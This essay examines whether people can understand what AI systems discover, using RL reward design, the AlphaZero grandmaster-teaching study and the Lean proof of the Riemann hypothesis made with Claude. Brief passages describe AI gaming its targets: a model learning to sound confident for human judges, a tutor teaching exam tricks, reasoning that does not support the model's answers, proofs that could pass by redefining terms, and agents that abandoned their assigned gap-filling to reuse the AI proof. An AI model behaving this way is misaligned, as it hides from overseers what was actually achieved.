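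A model can be given partial credit without a teacher's solution, as long as something can measure its progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model had to produce a film quotation that it originally got right about 0.5 per cent of the time. All-or-nothing rewards didn't help, but more detailed rewards raised its success rate to nearly 50 per cent.

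Qu concludes that whether this training creates abilities or sharpens existing ones depends on what the model could do beforehand. That fits most of the evidence, although many of the experiments used small models and artificial tasks. The answer may also depend on the kind of ability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that training on results helps models recall facts they have already learned, but mostly doesn't teach them new ones.

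### Fields without an automatic check

No program can reliably tell whether a history of the French Revolution is insightful or a new constitution is wise. In fields like these, developers often reward a system for answers that people prefer. Silver and Sutton think this creates an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system can't learn a better strategy if the people judging its answers don't recognise the strategy as better.

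But this ceiling is higher than the one in the original worry. People can often recognise good work they could never have produced. A reader who couldn't have written *Middlemarch* can tell that it is better than her own novel. A machine that learned from her judgements could therefore write much better than she does, though it might not learn to write anything whose merits she would miss. Combining many people's judgements would remove some of their random errors but not their shared biases. If most judges prefer confident answers, the machine will learn to sound confident.

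Silver and Sutton propose rewarding a system for the results of its actions instead of for people's opinions of those actions in advance. Someone who has eaten a cake knows more about how it tastes than an expert who has only read the recipe. A health assistant could learn from its users' sleep and heart rates, and a language tutor from its pupils' exam results. Users would say what they wanted and how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust its rewards accordingly.

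This should work best where results come quickly and often. A country, for example, can't test a thousand constitutions for fifty years each. Results can also be misleading. A language tutor might raise exam marks by teaching tricks that don't help students in conversation.

Even a reliable check may cover only part of what people want. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't ensure that its written reasoning supports or affects those answers. A medical program might learn to name the right disease and still give a poor explanation for its diagnosis.

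Skills learned in fields where answers can be checked reliably might carry over to other fields. A model that has learned to look for its own mistakes in algebra may also look for them in an essay on the French Revolution. But any improvement in the essay would be hard to measure, because historians would have to judge it, and they might disagree.

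## Whether people can understand what they could not have found

If a chess player learns why a program's suggested move is good, she can find others like it, and her choice limit shrinks. If she could never understand why, however long she studied it, she also has an understanding limit.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether four chess grandmasters could learn new ideas from the self-taught program AlphaZero. The four were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

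AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, and the layer the researchers mainly used produces 16,384 of them. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

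To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They looked for the smallest weights that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here v is the set of weights, ‖v‖₁ is their total size ignoring minus signs, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the preferred line and a worse one. The condition always holds when every weight is zero, so that solution has to be ruled out. Suppose the layer produced three numbers, 2, 7 and 4 for the preferred line and 5, 3 and 4 for the worse one. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the rest gives scores of 7 and 3, so the second number may represent whatever made the preferred line better. The researchers reversed the inequality where AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something.

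They first tried the method on concepts that people already have names for. Strengthening one of these concepts in the network could make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the weights capture something the program uses.

### What the filters removed

Most of the concepts the method finds are of little interest, because people already know them or they apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas the program had learned late in its training.

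The researchers then kept only concepts they could teach to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They counted a concept as teachable if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

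The last filter was for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between people, and recorded the network's numbers for each position. They tried to rebuild each concept's weights by combining patterns from one set or the other, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every thousand original concepts passed both filters.

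AlphaZero's own games also produced about 5 per cent more independent patterns in the main layer than the human games did. This is only weak evidence of knowledge that people lack, because the comparison shows how AlphaZero represents human games, not what the players were thinking.

### How the grandmasters did

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

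| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one by only a single puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero games, so some of the improvement could have come from learning that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves, rather than from grasping the particular concepts.

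The players' comments are better evidence of understanding. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from another square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen later in one variation. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster explained why provoking the pawn move was clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand, and solved two of four afterwards.

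Teaching didn't always help. Before any teaching, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but then missed the right move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

AlphaZero's concepts were mostly new ways of combining and applying familiar ideas. AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to how many pieces it has, and switches play more readily from one side of the board to the other. Grandmasters already knew about space, king safety and sacrifices, so they had much of what they needed to understand the concepts.

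The experiment shows that people can learn some ideas they hadn't found, but not what share of AlphaZero's ideas they could learn. The teachability filter was designed to select ideas that are easy to pass on. It tested them on a network built like AlphaZero, so it could have kept ideas that are hard for people and removed ideas that people could learn. The 97.6 per cent it removed may have included both noise and ideas that would reveal a limit to what people can understand.

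Researchers reported at the 2025 machine-learning conference NeurIPS that a chess model's representations become less like human concepts in its deeper layers. In early layers, they could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people don't have, or they may discard information they no longer need as they turn a judgement about the position into a move. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar discarding of information to explain why individual pieces were slightly harder to detect in the part of AlphaZero that estimates who is winning.

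### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides a harder test, because a proof can be much longer than a chess variation. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this count by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which equals zero at infinitely many points. According to the hypothesis, all of these points lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

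On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it, which he had made with the company's AI model, Claude. He published only code, with no paper explaining the proof. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

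Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof produced by AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? The third question matters because someone could quietly redefine "zero" so that the theorem became trivial.

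Volunteers answered these questions within days. They confirmed that the new proof establishes the statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's standard library. Rubinstein compiled every file and ran each one through Lean's kernel without errors. The proof also passed a second, independently written kernel. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

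But on 22 November, Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge had outlined its main idea. An older method proves a similar result in another setting using polynomials that equal zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition, and Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of transformations. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the outline didn't make sense to experts, one of whom said that only the Lean code gave a reason to take it seriously.

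### Typing it out

Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke and that he had deliberately made the text as long as he could. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure is 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of the proof is probably unnecessary.

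If a line of the code averages 40 characters, 17 million lines contain 680 million characters. At 200 characters a minute, a typist would need 3.4 million minutes, or about 57,000 hours, to copy them. That is about 28 years at 2,000 hours a year, so one person could copy the whole proof in a career. A hundred typists sharing the work could finish in under four months.

So there is no range limit here, and the rate limit doesn't put the proof wholly out of reach. Understanding takes longer than typing, but a mathematician who could absorb 20 of the 60,000 pages a day, for 250 days a year, would finish in 12 years. The strongest case is for a choice limit, since mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years and had not published a successful one. Even so, Claude seems to have succeeded only with Alpöge's expert guidance.

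It is much less clear whether there is also a limit to what people can understand. A person who copied all 17 million lines of the proof might understand no more than a child who copies out a dictated proof. But failing to understand it after a few days is poor evidence that people never could.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, which he had made with colleagues and Claude. At the same assumed speed and line length, a person could type it in about 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks.

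*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes how this happened. Volunteers had tried deleting code that the final theorems never used, but found that this would shorten the proof by at most about 8 per cent. Sernau instead replaced definitions with their full contents, which turned the proof into one long argument. He could then see simplifications that had been hidden while the relevant steps were in different files. Afterwards he reorganised the argument into definitions again. Some parts needed entirely new reasoning.

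Only 6.6 per cent of the original code belonged to the final argument. The rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Much of the code therefore covered mathematics that at least some experts already knew, so its total length is a poor measure of how difficult the final argument is.

Jay estimates that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 ordinary pages, but that estimate relies on Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 instead gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, because compact code fits more reasoning into each line. Sernau's team also made a more readable version, with about 300,000 lines of code and a guide to its structure. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both versions, and when they came out, no mathematician had read the proof in full.

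Rubinstein has meanwhile been writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI systems. The 22 November draft, which is 265 pages long, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it proves outright. The draft is far from a complete explanation, but it divides the work into pieces that specialists can study separately.

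This doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the whole proof, because a reader can follow every step of an argument and still not see why it works. But the original length evidently had more to do with how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof than with how hard the theorem was. Anyone arguing that people could never understand the proof would have to base that claim on the ideas that remain in the shorter versions.

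### A rival proof without AI

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a human-written one in *Hurried Announcement*. It was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised hypothesis for twelve years. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, had been studying the draft closely for months. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it, but now thought it best to release it at once.

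Within about eight hours, readers using various AI models had reported problems with the draft. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) reports in *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* that the mathematical physicist John Baez then noticed that chapter 13, which was supposed to derive the conclusion, was only a placeholder. The draft was not a proof as of 25 November. Masullo himself said that it was nowhere near ready to submit and that the last few chapters contained many errors.

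If Masullo completes the proof without AI, he will show that people could have found one unaided. The choice limit would then have been a matter of a few years, though the machine would still have found a proof first. It may be hard to tell whether he did it without AI. Baez observed that some AI agents working on the gaps gave up halfway and used Alpöge and Claude's proof instead. If a machine fills the hardest gap, the finished proof won't show what people could have done alone.

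But if Masullo fails, that won't show that humans could not have found the theorem. Fermat's last theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two other cubes and that the same holds for every higher power, went without a proof for more than 350 years. Mathematicians in 1980 could have taken this as strong evidence of a human limit, but Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

### The proof that experts unpacked

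OpenAI had already released a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, among 377 results announced on 6 October 2026. Mathematicians have long known that the zeros Riemann was interested in lie within a strip. His hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle, while the weaker one is only that they stay at least some fixed distance from the edges. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

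Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof. Many mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

This was a choice limit without an understanding limit. Mathematicians had the necessary ideas and failed to combine them, but could follow the combination once they saw it. The grandmasters' experience with AlphaZero was similar. The mathematical experts had an advantage, though, because the proof relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered. A proof that used unfamiliar methods throughout might have taken them much longer to understand.

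The full Riemann proof may be a larger case of the same kind. Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, the proof seems to draw on modern work across several areas of number theory and geometry. If so, it is hard to understand because few people know all of that work, though many experts each know some of it.

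### Digesting a proof

Tao ranks three AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them. A result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranks highest. It shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and it has both a proof that people can read and one in Lean. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, comes second. Its general strategy is clear, but Tao says a properly written proof will take more work. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expects digesting it to take some time, though mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge questions.

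A readable paper doesn't always solve the problem. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the written proof of an earlier Navier–Stokes result from OpenAI didn't correspond to the Lean proof. A reader could therefore have understood the whole paper without learning why the theorem checked in Lean was true, and the check gave no assurance that the paper was right.

People may also rely more and more on machines to digest proofs. Claude produced the readable version of the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein used three AI systems to write his guide. This help could let people understand more before they reach a limit, because a machine that can find a proof may also be able to explain it as slowly and simply as the reader needs. But people would also depend on the machine to judge which parts matter. The best evidence of understanding would be a mathematician using the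 new ideas to prove something else without help.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and that mathematicians have to be able to share it. Someone who follows a proof has her own reason to believe the theorem, so she doesn't have to trust an expert or anybody else who says it is true. Proofs also give mathematicians ideas they can use elsewhere.

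The opposing view is that a proof only has to establish that the theorem is true, and a formal proof does this best. Ordinary proofs skip steps and often contain small mistakes. De Toffoli and Duede note that, according to the standard explanation, people can still rely on these proofs because someone could, in principle, turn them into formal ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a successful check in Lean the strongest available, although he also expects mathematicians to spend years distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof.

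The argument from trust is weaker than it was. The short version of the proof takes an hour or two to build on a good ordinary computer, so a mathematician can check it without relying on Anthropic. She still has to trust her computer and the kernel, but several independently written kernels have given the same result. Mathematicians who read proofs in the usual way also rely on results from other fields that they have never checked.

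The argument from ideas is stronger. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and knowing that it is true would be enough to establish them. But mathematicians also want a proof because they expect it to explain something about the primes and provide methods for other problems, and a proof file that nobody can explain doesn't yet do that.

It seems best to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem and that people have not yet understood the proof. If a proof had to be intelligible, the same file could fail to be a proof in November and become one the following year, when somebody explained it, even though the file hadn't changed. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this, since they are interested in what proofs do for a community of mathematicians. But then they are describing an additional achievement, which matters a great deal but isn't needed for the theorem to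 be true.

### Theorems without short proofs

Sernau could shorten the Riemann proof because a shorter one existed, but a shorter proof won't always exist. Suppose a formula took the length of any provable statement and gave a maximum length for its shortest proof. A program could then test whether any statement was provable by generating every string up to that length and checking whether one was a proof. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement of arithmetic. So no such formula exists, however large the maximums it gives, and some fairly short statements must have only enormous proofs. For some of them, even the shortest proof would have more characters than the universe has atoms, so machines couldn't write it out either.

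Machines can produce other proofs that are far too long for people. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues studied sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. They asked whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no such set was all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. Their computer proof that it is impossible up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. At 200 characters a minute, a person would need almost two million years to type it.

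Mathematicians understand the question and the method, which was to divide the possible colourings into a vast number of cases and rule out each one. Nobody can say why the colouring first fails at 7,825. A better proof might reveal a reason, but the cases themselves may be the shortest explanation, and then a more intelligent mind would have nothing further to understand.
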